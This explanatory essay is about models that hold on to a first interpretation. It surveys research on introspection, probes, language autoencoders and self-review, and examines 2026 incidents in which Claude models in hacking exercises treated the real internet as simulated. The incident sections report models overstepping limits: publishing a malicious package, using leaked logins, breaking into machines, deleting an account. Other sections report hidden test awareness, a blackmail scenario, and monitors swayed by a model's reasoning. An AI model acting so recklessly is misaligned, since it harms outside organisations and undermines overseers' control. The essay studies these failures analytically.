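Number sequences provide a simpler test, because researchers can list the valid answers. The sequence 7, 11, 15 could continue with 19, if the rule is to add 4 each time. It could also continue with another 15, if the rule combines multiples of 3 with 3 in binary. In *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity*, Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI models such sequences along with the types of rule that could have produced them.

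They wanted to know whether a model that answers "19" has also given weight to 15. Their test counts a valid alternative c as considered if

P(c | sequence) > P(z | sequence) for every invalid answer z

To pass, a valid alternative must be more probable than every wrong number, so it can't pass just because the model spreads some probability over everything. The valid alternatives usually passed for text-davinci-003, the only model whose probabilities were available. When the model had to choose the rule instead of the next number, they passed at most 30% of the time.

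A model can pass the test while giving an alternative little weight. The median log-probability was about −13.8 for valid answers that the model didn't choose and −20.7 for invalid ones. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, a typical valid alternative was a thousand times as likely as an invalid one but had only about a one-in-a-million chance of appearing, so repeated sampling would almost never produce it.

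Asking for the alternatives didn't reliably produce them either. When Bartsch and colleagues prompted three models to list every possible answer, the lists included at most 41% of the valid next numbers and 49% of the valid rules. The models' estimates of their own consistency were also inaccurate. GPT-4 often gave a next number and a matching rule, but its estimates of how often it did so were too low.

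More recent work has found competing answers inside much larger models. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a code tool for a sum whose answer was 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. When the researchers traced which features had affected the answer, they found one for numbers ending in 92, which came from the tool's output, and a more influential one for numbers ending in 91, which the network had computed earlier, while reading the question.

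Opus 4.6 was right to give its own answer instead of the tool's, so this isn't a case of lock-in. But if its first calculation had been wrong, the same behavior could have made it ignore a correct tool result, and the user would have had no sign that there were two conflicting answers.

### Used but not available to report

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 study from the *Transformer Circuits* research site, suggests why a model might use information that it doesn't state. It introduces the Jacobian lens, which finds a pattern of activations for each word in the vocabulary. On average across many texts, that pattern would make the model more likely to write the word now or later.

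In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When the researchers asked for the next word, the model gave a suitable adjective, but "adjective" was not among the lens's top words anywhere in the passage. When they asked what part of speech would come next, "adjective" was among the top words at three positions. The network used the grammatical category in both cases, but the category's name was available for the model to report only when the researchers asked for the part of speech.

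The researchers also split the activation pattern for a concept into two parts: a combination of the patterns that the lens links to words, and the remainder. The first part accounted for only 6 to 7% of the variation in the pattern, but it had most of the influence on what the model reported. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 had to think of an item in a category, such as sports, and name it. Replacing the first part with that of another item put the new item among the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time. Replacing the remainder instead, scaled to the same strength, did so only 5% of the time.

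These experiments concern concepts, not rejected interpretations. If interpretations work the same way, a rejected interpretation could affect a model's output even though most of its representation lies outside the part that the model can report.

### Turning activations into sentences

A probe can find only what its makers trained it to find. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) instead describes an activation in ordinary sentences, without anyone having to specify what to look for. It consists of a verbaliser and a reconstructor, both adapted from the language model under study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train them together:

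1. The verbaliser receives the activations from one token and writes a short description.
2. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to reproduce the activations.
3. Software measures the error as the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction, ‖h − R(V(h))‖², where V is the verbaliser and R the reconstructor.
4. RL makes the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions that lead to small errors, while the reconstructor learns from the correct activations.

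Before this stage, the researchers train both parts on text summaries written by another Claude model. Without these summaries, some early runs produced garbled text even as the reconstructions improved. The finished descriptions captured 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations. The training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than true descriptions. It therefore doesn't guarantee that the method turns Claude's thoughts into text, which is how Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, presents it.

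In one early success, NLA descriptions helped researchers diagnose something close to lock-in. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in other languages. In one case it replied in Russian to a distressed user who had mentioned vodka. The descriptions referred to Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. The descriptions led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they then found prompts that had been translated into English but paired with replies in the original language. Training had apparently taught the model to look for a hidden native language, so every fresh instance would share that preference.

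### Suspicions that the model doesn't state

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used NLAs to check whether Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. In one safety test, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and that he is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. In one run, the model declined to and wrote nothing about a test, but an NLA description included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

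For a broader comparison, the researchers took descriptions from 50 random tokens in each transcript and counted the transcript as test-aware if any description referred to a test. More than 5% of transcripts were test-aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned a test in its text. The method also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations.

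Nobody can observe the model's belief directly, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed when that belief should change. Editing the activations towards or away from test awareness moved the measure in the expected direction. Rewriting prompts to look more like ordinary use lowered the measure or left it the same on all eleven evaluations, though several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

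The percentages are not probabilities that the model believed it was in a test. A transcript was flagged if any of its 50 descriptions mentioned a test, which magnifies rare mistakes. If one description in a thousand wrongly mentioned a test, independently of the others, about 5% of transcripts would be flagged by mistake. Some hits may also reflect familiarity rather than suspicion. For example, the researchers counted a reference to a "GPQA-style question", which names a well-known science benchmark but might only describe the question's format.

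The method also missed cases on the blackmail test, where the model's responses openly mentioned being tested more often than the NLA detected it. Fifty tokens are a small sample of a long response, and even the NLA's descriptions of tokens right next to the open statement did not mention a test.

### When the descriptions are wrong

NLA descriptions often contain made-up claims. When Opus 4.6 processed a text about Korean historical records, the NLA's description included a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about the general theme were more often correct than specific details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the descriptions of nearby tokens. These checks covered only claims about the text the model was processing, and there is no text to check claims about the model's beliefs against.

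Repeated mentions of a reading also don't prove that the activations contain it. The verbaliser is itself a language model, so it could infer something plausible that an activation doesn't contain, and it might make the same inference at every token.

Causal editing partly protects against this. In one experiment, researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number but hinted that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model nearly always gave an even one. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, while a random change of the same kind had less effect. This suggests that the description had captured something the model used. But the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through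 Anthropic's public service.

Anthropic used NLAs on the models that mistook the internet for a simulation and found weak signs of unstated doubt. It also uses the template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word in a large body of text. The lens scores only single words, so a high score for "perhaps" doesn't show what the uncertainty is about.

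### What an internal signal could add

The most useful thing an internal signal could provide is a way to tell overlooked evidence from evidence that the model registered but didn't act on. Return to the patient with chest pain, and suppose that researchers have a well-tested probe for "embolism". They could record its output before and after adding the past blood clot to his history:

| Probe's output for embolism | Model's answer | Likely explanation |
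|---|---|---|
| Rises | Changes to embolism | The model revised its reading |
| Rises | Stays at pneumothorax | The clot registered, but other evidence or habit outweighed it |
| Stays the same | Stays at pneumothorax | The model overlooked the clot or doesn't know what it implies, or the probe missed the change |

The second pattern would be a reason to ask for a second opinion or show the evidence to a fresh instance of the model. In the third, pointing out the clot or supplying medical information might help more. Causal editing could then test whether the signal for embolism influences the diagnosis.

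Signs that the rejected reading is still active can't show that the answer is wrong. Pythia's features for both readings were active on ordinary ambiguous text, and a good doctor who settles on pneumothorax should still have embolism in mind. A detector would also need a standard for how much the evidence should matter, which the activations don't provide.

Probes also require someone to know the rejected reading in advance and have labelled examples of it. That is feasible for 49 illnesses but not for every way of misunderstanding a user. NLAs avoid this requirement, but they generate about 500 tokens per activation, which takes too much compute to run on every token of a long task. A probe takes little compute, so it could monitor the whole task for a few known problems, and an NLA could describe the points it flags. If either tool found no other reading, that would be weak evidence that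 none was present.

Such a detector would also be separate from the model. Sonnet 4.5 used a grammatical category before it could report the category's name, so finding a rejected reading in a network's activations doesn't show that the model itself could notice it.

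## What would count as a model noticing its own lock-in?

Suppose the assistant in the spa example has applied the price to both kinds of business, and has kept doing so through three remarks that don't fit. It could then do any of four things that people might describe as noticing:

- **Noticing unprompted:** before anyone asks, it writes that it has been filtering the spas by price and that the user's remarks suggest otherwise.
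- **Answering correctly when asked:** if the user asks in neutral words whether it has misread the request, it says yes in conversations where it has and no in those where it hasn't.
- **Conceding when challenged:** the user complains that it keeps ignoring them, and it agrees.
- **Changing course:** it stops filtering the spas by price.

Each of these can happen without the others. An assistant that agrees with every complaint will concede without checking anything. If a user finally says "show me every spa, whatever it costs", an assistant can change course without noticing that it was stuck.

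Models often fail to notice their own lock-in unprompted. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, includes an exchange in which one person says they need to give a lot of backstory and the other replies "Drop the lore man." The reply could mean "go ahead and tell it" or "forget about it". When asked what it implied, DeepSeek R1 said that the listener didn't want to hear the backstory at all. The model didn't mention the other meaning.

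### Monitoring and control

In 1990 the psychologists Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens described thinking as having two levels, an object level that does a task and a meta level that tracks how the task is going. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level to the meta level, as when someone feels that an answer is wrong. Control is the meta level's influence on the object level, as when that feeling makes the person start again. Either can occur alone. A student may sense that an answer is wrong and hand it in anyway, or may recheck every answer without any sense of which ones need it.

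Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Metacognition in LLMs* that language model researchers often call any reflection followed by a revised answer "metacognition". But a revision by itself is evidence only of control.

*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (Theron, 2026) tested monitoring and control separately in four open models with 7 to 15 billion parameters. The models solved maths problems in steps and, after each step, stated how confident they were that everything so far was correct. Claude Opus 5.5, which had the reference solutions, then located the first mistake in 2,017 of the attempts.

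At the step containing the mistake, the models' average confidence was between 95.1% and 99.9%. It fell by ten points or more at 8.7% of the mistakes in Llama-3.1-8B and at no more than 1.6% in the other three models. Theron also compared steps at the same position in a solution. There, the stated confidence separated sound steps from those at or after a mistake with a score of 50 to 56%, compared with 50% for guessing.

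To test control, Theron cut attempts off just after the mistake, set the stated confidence to either 95% or 10%, and had the model continue. The same change to error-free attempts showed how much harm false doubt does.

| Model | Mistake: right answer after "95%" | Mistake: right answer after "10%" | No mistake: right answer after "95%" | No mistake: right answer after "10%" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
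| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 27.5% | 92.6% | 89.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6% | 20.8% | 81.8% | 68.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.7% | 8.4% | 69.7% | 62.1% |
| Phi-4 | 2.0% | 24.5% | 93.8% | 75.7% |

The models could act on doubt but almost never expressed it where it was needed, and misplaced doubt lowered their scores. For Llama, doubt added 10.2 points when there was a mistake and took away 13.0 when there wasn't, so an alarm that triggers doubt would help only if more than 56% of its warnings were correct (13.0 ÷ (10.2 + 13.0)).

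All four models date from 2024 and had to state their confidence in a fixed format. Newer models, or a different way of asking, might do better.

### The argument that a self-check must fail

There is a simple argument that a model can't detect its own lock-in:

1. A locked-in model interprets evidence through its current reading.
2. A check in the same conversation uses the same weights and has the same text before it, so it starts from the same reading.
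3. The check will therefore interpret the contrary evidence just as the model did before, and find nothing wrong.

The reader described earlier took three remarks against interpretation A as slight support for it and ended up 87% sure of it. If asked whether they had ignored anything, this reader could reread the remarks and honestly report that they had considered every one.

The argument works for that reader because their bias reverses the evidence, but most bias may be weaker. A reader who treats each 3:1 remark as 1.5:1 needs seven remarks to bring an 80% belief below 20%, while an unbiased reader needs three. With enough evidence, the biased reader could still reach the right conclusion by going back over all of it.

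*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) found that a single review in the original session did about as well as one in a fresh session, which suggests that a check doesn't always inherit the bias of its context. The test used 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts containing 150 planted errors. Reviews were scored by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real. The fresh session scored 28.6% and the single review in the original session 27.1%, a difference small enough to be chance. A second review in the original session scored only 21.7%.

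This is a mild test of the argument, since a planted error should be easier for a model to correct than a reading it has relied on throughout. The fresh session was also at a disadvantage. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) notes that the comparison varied both whether the reviewer could see the original request and whether it could see the conversation. A fresh session without the biased context may also lack the remarks that showed what the user wanted.

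A check can also use a different question from the main task. While the assistant is working out what query the user wants, someone could ask it, "Which of the user's requests would be pointless if every spa cost $150?" The request to sort by price is an obvious answer, and finding it doesn't require the model to doubt itself. Similarly, Su and Cardie's models flagged most ambiguous questions when asked to look for ambiguity but seldom mentioned it otherwise.

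Theron's experiment shows that a model can recover from a misleading context. When Theron added a sentence saying that a particular step seemed to contain an error, Llama's rate of correct answers rose from 13.4% to 35.2%, even though the faulty reasoning was still in the text. But the added sentence identified the faulty step, which a model checking itself would have to find on its own.

A check may also be able to use information that isn't in the text. In one experiment from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), Claude Opus 4.1 read a sentence and had to say what word came to mind. Lindsey replaced its response with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually said it was an accident. Lindsey then added the activation pattern for "bread" while the model was reading the original sentence. The text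 was unchanged, but the model accepted the word as its own more often, and sometimes invented a reason for choosing it. Adding the pattern only after the word had appeared didn't have this effect.

The model's answer therefore depended partly on activations from before the word appeared. If a rejected reading leaves a trace in the activations, a self-check might be able to use it. Such a check can also go wrong, since changing the activations in the experiment led the model to claim a word it hadn't chosen.

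A model can also have an internal signal that doesn't reach its answers. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, gave the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 nine sentences and strongly disturbed its activations on one of them. Early in the model's training, a probe identified the disturbed sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance (11.1%). By the end of pretraining, the model was right 89.6% of the time, but 37.7% when the researchers disturbed a later layer. The simple argument therefore describes one way a self-check can fail, and researchers would need to measure whether a particular check does.

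### Confession is not detection

A model that says "You're right, I was biased" may say this to everyone. To learn anything from the admission, we also need to know how often the model makes it when it is *not* locked in. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to separate people's ability to detect something from their readiness to say yes, gives a measure of this:

d′ = z(share of locked-in cases with an admission) − z(share of open cases with an admission)

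Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 10% becomes −1.28. A d′ of zero means the model reports bias equally often in both kinds of case. The table compares two hypothetical models.

| | Apologetic model | Selective model |
|---|---|---|
| Admits bias when locked in | 95 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Admits bias when open | 90 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
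| d′ | 0.36 | 1.5 |
| Chance of lock-in after an admission, if 20% of all cases are locked in | 21% | 60% |

The apologetic model catches more cases of lock-in, but its admissions barely change the odds that it is locked in. The selective model misses 40 cases in 100, but an admission from it triples those odds. If the selective model admitted bias more readily, its d′ would not change. At that d′, a model that admitted bias in 90 of 100 open cases would also admit it in more than 99 of 100 locked-in ones. The models that mistook the real internet for a simulation admitted bias when questioned, and those admissions also need to be compared with how often the same models admit bias in open cases.

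Self-review can produce this pattern. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) found that a model reviewing its own answers caught more errors than any other reviewer, but it also rejected 35% of the answers that were already right, and accuracy didn't improve significantly. A reviewer from a different model family caught fewer errors but produced the only significant gain in accuracy. The model reviewing itself rejected 6.6 answers for each useful repair, while the outside reviewer rejected 2.3. After 15 of its 18 mistaken rejections, the self-reviewing model gave the same correct answer again.

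Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, measured how selective 20 models were across 524 questions. On most of them, the model chose after answering whether to keep or withdraw its answer. The main score is the withdraw delta:

withdraw delta = P(withdraw | answer wrong) − P(withdraw | answer right)

By the same subtraction, the apologetic model above would score 5 points and the selective one 50. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average, at 39 points, and GPT-5.4 scored 28. Five models, four of them versions of Gemini, kept at least 95% of their answers and had average scores near zero. DeepSeek R1, which had missed the second meaning of "Drop the lore man", withdrew 91 to 99% of its answers. On four of the five tasks with this choice, every answer it gave was right, so all its withdrawals on those tasks were unnecessary.

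Cacioli suggests that the models that keep nearly everything may monitor their answers without using the result. The data are equally consistent with no monitoring, since both would lead to the same choices. The categories are also rough, because each model answered each question only once and moving the cut-offs by five points would reclassify about half of the models.

The most discouraging result for detecting lock-in comes from six learning-task questions that Cacioli designed to mislead. Seventeen of the 20 models got all six wrong, chose to keep every answer, and bet that every one was right. Sonnet's withdraw delta was 8 points on the learning task but 93 on a number-comparison task. A model that spots its errors in one area may therefore miss them in another, perhaps especially where a question invites a familiar but wrong approach.

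### Reports about internal states

Other researchers have tested whether models can report their internal activity, regardless of whether an answer is right. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) adapted neurofeedback, in which people learn to regulate their brain activity by watching a measurement of it. The researchers recorded a model's activations on sentences about moral and immoral acts, and labelled each sentence 0 or 1 according to how strongly it activated a chosen pattern. They then showed the model labelled examples and asked it to label a new sentence.

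Llama-3.1-8B did better with more examples, especially when the pattern corresponded to morality. It did worse on patterns that accounted for little of the variation in its activations, and it fell well short of what was theoretically possible. Li and colleagues concluded that models can monitor a small part of their internal activity.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found a simpler explanation. A classifier trained on the words' initial representations, before any further processing by the network, predicted the labels for the main patterns of variation at least as well as the model did. When they shuffled the moral labels before using them to find the morality pattern, the resulting pattern in the activations was no longer tied to morality, and the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always giving the more common label. The model may therefore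 have learned that one label goes with wrongdoing, which it could tell from the sentence alone.

Lindsey's best-known experiment avoids this problem because the text stays the same. Lindsey obtained an activation pattern for a word such as "dust", told the model that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into its network, and asked whether it detected one. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injection before writing the word, and then named the right concept, in about 20% of trials. It reported none in 100 trials without an injection. If the true false-alarm rate is 1%, d′ is at least 1.5, similar to that of the selective model above, so the reports were informative even though Opus 4.1 missed most of the injections.

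The model did much worse without an explanation of what to look for. When asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it said "yes" 42% of the time with an injection and 20% without, but only two of 50 responses suggested any awareness of the injected concept. Better methods might improve detection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) raised it by about 50% by removing activation patterns linked to refusals.

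Singh and colleagues argue that success in Lindsey's test could reflect a general sensitivity to anything unusual. They added a condition that left the model's activations alone and instead told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B could tell injections from ordinary trials, but they often mistook the prompted obsession for an injection. They still couldn't reliably separate the two when "the prompt was manipulated" was one of the options. The researchers couldn't run this test on Lindsey's Claude models. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, likewise found that large open models could detect that something was wrong even when they couldn't reliably identify the injected concept.

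A general ability to notice unusual things is a poor way to detect lock-in, because a locked-in reading comes from the model's ordinary processing. An injected pattern is different because it is foreign to the conversation. Llama 3-70B, for example, normally applied a modifier to both nouns. Anything unusual would more likely be in the evidence against the reading, such as the request to sort the spas by price. A model that reacted to the unusual request would have a useful warning sign without having examined its own state.

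Detecting lock-in is easier than introspection in one respect, because a model could do it by rereading its transcript, just as people can discover that they were biased by rereading their notes. Singh and colleagues require an introspective report to depend on information that can't be recovered from the input, and to come from a representation of the model's own internal state. However, another model reading the same transcript might detect the lock-in just as well.

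### From wrong answers to wrong readings

Theron's experiment, the self-review study and most of Cacioli's questions concern whether an answer or a step is correct. Lindsey injects concepts into a model, and Li and colleagues' labels describe sentences about moral behaviour. None of these results shows whether a model can detect that it has kept an interpretation for too long.

A model's confidence in its answer is a poor substitute for confidence in its reading of the task, because it can misread the task and still give an answer that passes. *Prospective Interpretation Risk* (2026) studied messages that one language model sends to another and scored separately whether the receiver understood the task and whether its answer was right. When the receiver misread the task, its answer still passed 32% of the time. Far more often, the receiver understood the task but got the answer wrong. A model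 that used even perfect judgments of its answers to detect misreadings would therefore miss many of them and wrongly flag many correct readings.

Cacioli's attention task comes closest to testing the choice of interpretation. In one sample question, the model reads an ambiguous passage after a context that favours one interpretation, says which interpretation is right, and then chooses whether to keep or withdraw its answer. But the paper doesn't report withdrawal rates for these passages, and the task has only ten questions of each type. Choosing the favoured interpretation also counts as lock-in only if later evidence goes against it.

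A direct test could work as follows:

1. Run many conversations in which a model adopts a reading and then receives further evidence. In some the evidence should contradict the reading, and in others support it.
2. Check how far the model's belief moves, by making it give a probability for each reading in a separate copy of the conversation. This sorts the conversations into locked-in and open ones.
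3. Record whether the model raises the problem by itself. Then ask it, in the same neutral words every time, whether it has given any of the evidence too little weight, and calculate d′ from the answers.
4. Put the same question to a fresh instance that has only the transcript. If it does as well, the original model's answer gives no evidence of special access to its own state.
5. Let the original conversation continue without further hints, and see whether the model changes course more often after an admission than after a denial.

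Step 1 needs supporting evidence because a model should sometimes stand by its first reading. If the test included only mistaken readings, a model that always said it was wrong would score well. Step 3 should ask a question whose answer researchers can check, such as "Which remark fits your reading least well?", rather than "Are you biased?", which invites an apology.

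## Models that took the real internet for a simulation

In 2026 several Claude models misread their surroundings for hours at a time and harmed real organisations as a result. Anthropic was testing their hacking skills with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information, the "flag". Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. But the models could reach the internet, because Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that built the exercises, had misunderstood each other about the setup. The prompts also set no limits on where the models could look for the flag.

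### What the models did

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python code. PyPI removed it within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. One of them leaked login details, which Mythos 5 used to enter a security company's database.

An internal research model of roughly equal ability lost its practice target when the target machine shut down after 24 hours. The model searched for it, concluded that neighbouring machines belonged to other contestants, and broke into one of them. It stopped after recognising the name of a real company.

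Both of these models described the internet as a simulation, but the models in the other two incidents did not. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional one's, and attacked it in four runs. In one run, it deleted a user's account. Its reasoning described the company as real. When Anthropic later questioned the model at points in the transcript, it said 89% of the time that the company was real, but also said 75% of the time that it had permission to access the system.

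In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target. It tried to end the exercise, but a fault in Anthropic's software prevented it, and seven later attempts also failed. The model also took control of an unrelated machine and read one person's private information. In its reasoning, it never called the environment simulated, but it treated its targets as part of the exercise in 87% of the passages.

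All four models therefore acted on the same broad assumption, that whatever they could reach was part of the exercise. The belief that they were in a simulation was only one version of it. This matters for detection because Opus 4.7, if asked whether the company was real, would usually have answered correctly, and the answer would not have revealed its mistake.

### From false belief to biased reasoning

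Anthropic first treated the incidents as honest mistakes. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) described the first three, which the company had found by reviewing 141,006 test runs. Anthropic explained that the models had acted on a false belief about their environment, and called this closer to a failure of the test setup than a failure of the models to act as intended. Hacking exercises often contain realistic details, so a realistic target would not be clear evidence that a model had left the exercise. Anthropic was also encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped by itself.

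The July account already contained evidence that was hard to reconcile with a simple mistake. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet wasn't real, partly because the systems' clocks showed the year 2026.

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026), Anthropic wrote that its earlier claims about what Claude believed were too strong to base only on what Claude had said. It now attributed the incidents to biased reasoning and to recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when this could do harm. The research model's decision to stop also looked less reassuring, because when Anthropic ran the model again from that point, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

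The September assessment added the Opus 4.6 incident. Anthropic's first search had missed it, and staff came across it in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious.

METR has an agreement with Anthropic to investigate all four incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff. It had published no findings by early December 2026. Its other recent work on Anthropic concerns different questions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal risk report from August, and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) is about how much AI speeds up the company's research. So the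 published evidence on the four incidents comes almost entirely from Anthropic, whose models caused them, although it has released the Mythos 5 transcript for others to study.

A similar case provides outside evidence. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own hacking exercises with internet access deliberately switched on. In one run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real person's software project and created fake accounts to press for its acceptance. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs. AISI (2026) concluded that the attempted attack on the project caused no real-world harm. Its researchers then ran their own experiments on the model, though they discussed their findings with Anthropic as they went.

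### Showing the evidence to fresh instances

Anthropic's central test asked whether Mythos 5 could recognise the signs of a real system when it wasn't in the middle of the task. The test worked as follows:

1. Take what each tool returned during the original run, such as a web page or an error message.
2. Show each of these outputs by itself to a fresh instance of the same model.
3. Ask whether the output is evidence of a real system or a simulated one.
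4. Classify what the original model wrote about the same evidence in its chain of thought.
5. Compare how often each of them treated the evidence as a sign of a real system.

Anthropic did the same for the research model, but only for the roughly 50,000 tokens in which the model tested whether the internet was real.

| | Mythos 5 | Research model |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh instances: real | 79% | 66% |
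| During the run: real | 1% | 31% |
| During the run: simulated | 72% | 38% |
| During the run: ambiguous | not listed | 24% |
| During the run: took no position | 27% | 7% |

The 1% represents three cases. Three is 1% of about 300 actions, and the run had nearly 1,900, so the percentages probably cover only part of the run. In one of the three cases, Mythos 5 wrote that PyPI's protection against automated sign-ups "smells like the REAL internet". At its next action, it reconsidered and decided it was fairly confident that it was in a simulation. The model therefore raised the correct interpretation without prompting but didn't keep it.

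Anthropic suspects that training in many simulated environments has made its models too ready to conclude that they are in one. But fresh instances have the same weights as the original model and did not call most of the outputs simulated, so something about the run must also have contributed.

In 75% of Anthropic's replays of the research model's deliberation, the model wrongly concluded that its environment was a simulation, so a majority vote among replays would usually have produced the same mistake. Showing the evidence to fresh instances one piece at a time worked better than repeating the whole deliberation would have.

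However, the 66% comes from counting pieces of evidence and doesn't show how strong each one was. One strong clue can outweigh a dozen weak ones in either direction. The research model had found some real oddities. A well-known public storage site was missing, and some replies arrived faster than seemed possible over a real connection. But it had also found security certificates that exactly matched the genuine, published ones.

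### How much could the prompt explain?

The fresh instances lacked the original model's earlier reasoning, but they also answered a direct question that the original model could ignore, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of that reasoning. This makes little difference for Mythos 5. Even if it had answered "real" in every case where it took no position, its total would have risen only from 1% to 28%, still far below 79%.

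How ambiguous or silent cases are counted could matter much more for the research model. Counting them all as "real" would raise its figure from 31% to 62%, close to the fresh instances' 66%, but that is an extreme assumption. Leaving them out gives 45%, which still removes about two-fifths of the original gap between the research model and the fresh instances.

The fresh instances also lacked the prompt. A statement by the people running an exercise that everything in it is simulated is legitimate evidence. A reader who starts out nearly certain of a simulation can notice that a web page looks real and still reasonably treat it as simulated.

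The prompt's statement about internet access becomes weaker evidence, though, once outside websites respond. Either someone has built a convincing imitation of the internet, or the statement is wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of sealed exercises contain such an imitation and that 1% of exercises are open to the internet by mistake. The odds of a simulation are then about 5 to 1, a probability of 83%. If only one exercise in 20,000 were open by mistake, the odds would be about 1,000 to 1.

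To finish the calculation, we would need to know how often fresh instances call an output "real" when it comes from a good simulation. Anthropic doesn't report this rate. A login page may look the same either way, so the rate could be high. Call it f. If a hundred outputs are independent, and fresh instances label 79 of them "real" and 21 "simulated", the combined evidence for a real system is

(0.79 ÷ f)^79 × (0.21 ÷ (1 − f))^21

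The table shows how strongly a rational reader should then believe that the internet is real.

| f | Combined evidence for "real" | Belief in "real", from 5:1 against | Belief in "real", from 1,000:1 against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | about 3,600:1 | 99.9% | 78% |
| 70% | about 8:1 | 61% | 1% |
| 75% | about 1.6:1 | 24% | 0.2% |

If fresh instances label 60% of simulated outputs "real", the prompt can't justify Mythos 5's reading for long, even given very high confidence in the people who wrote it, but at 75% it could justify nearly all of that reading. Many of the outputs also came from the same few websites, so they were not independent. If a hundred of them carried only as much information as ten independent ones, the 3,600:1 ratio in the first row would shrink to about 2.3:1.

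The 79% and 1% therefore suggest lock-in, but it's unclear how much of the gap is bias. A better test would give fresh instances the prompt and all the earlier outputs, remove only the model's own reasoning, and ask them the same question. It would also include runs where the internet really was simulated.

Another Anthropic experiment comes close to this by accident. The company uses a version of Opus 4.8 to check transcripts for sabotage and serious recklessness after a run has ended. This monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it saw only the user's messages, the actions and their results. The prompt was presumably the same in both versions, so Mythos 5's reasoning was enough to make a different model accept its interpretation.

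This is evidence that the written reasoning passes the model's interpretation on to the monitor, although the monitor was judging whether the actions were acceptable, not whether the internet was real. Removing the reasoning doesn't always help. In the research model's run, the monitor flagged the incident only because the model had noticed the harm and written about it.

### Admissions that faded

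A change during a single run is harder to attribute to the prompt, which stayed the same throughout. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it committed to publishing the package, at around action 70, the model said they might in about 88% of its answers. The rate stayed near 60% until about action 170, then fell to about 15% by action 250. It later dropped to almost zero and was still there when the model published the package, at around action 1,400.

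The evidence should have pushed Mythos 5's answers toward saying the system was real. By then it had dealt with many more outside websites, and fresh instances of the model took most of what it encountered as a sign of a real system. Mythos 5 instead interpreted new evidence to fit its first reading. When security companies' scanners installed the package, it took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

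Less dangerous activity after the early peak might explain part of the decline in admissions, but not all of it. The model spent hundreds of actions trying to register accounts, which it could reasonably have described as unlikely to hurt anyone. The admissions still didn't return when it published the package or used the stolen login details.

Part of the pattern is related to compaction, in which software replaces a long transcript with a summary so that the model can keep working. Before the first compaction, at about action 870, the model still acknowledged possible real-world impact in about 5 to 25% of its answers. The rate then fell to near zero. After the second compaction, at about action 1,690, it jumped to about 40% and then settled around 30%.

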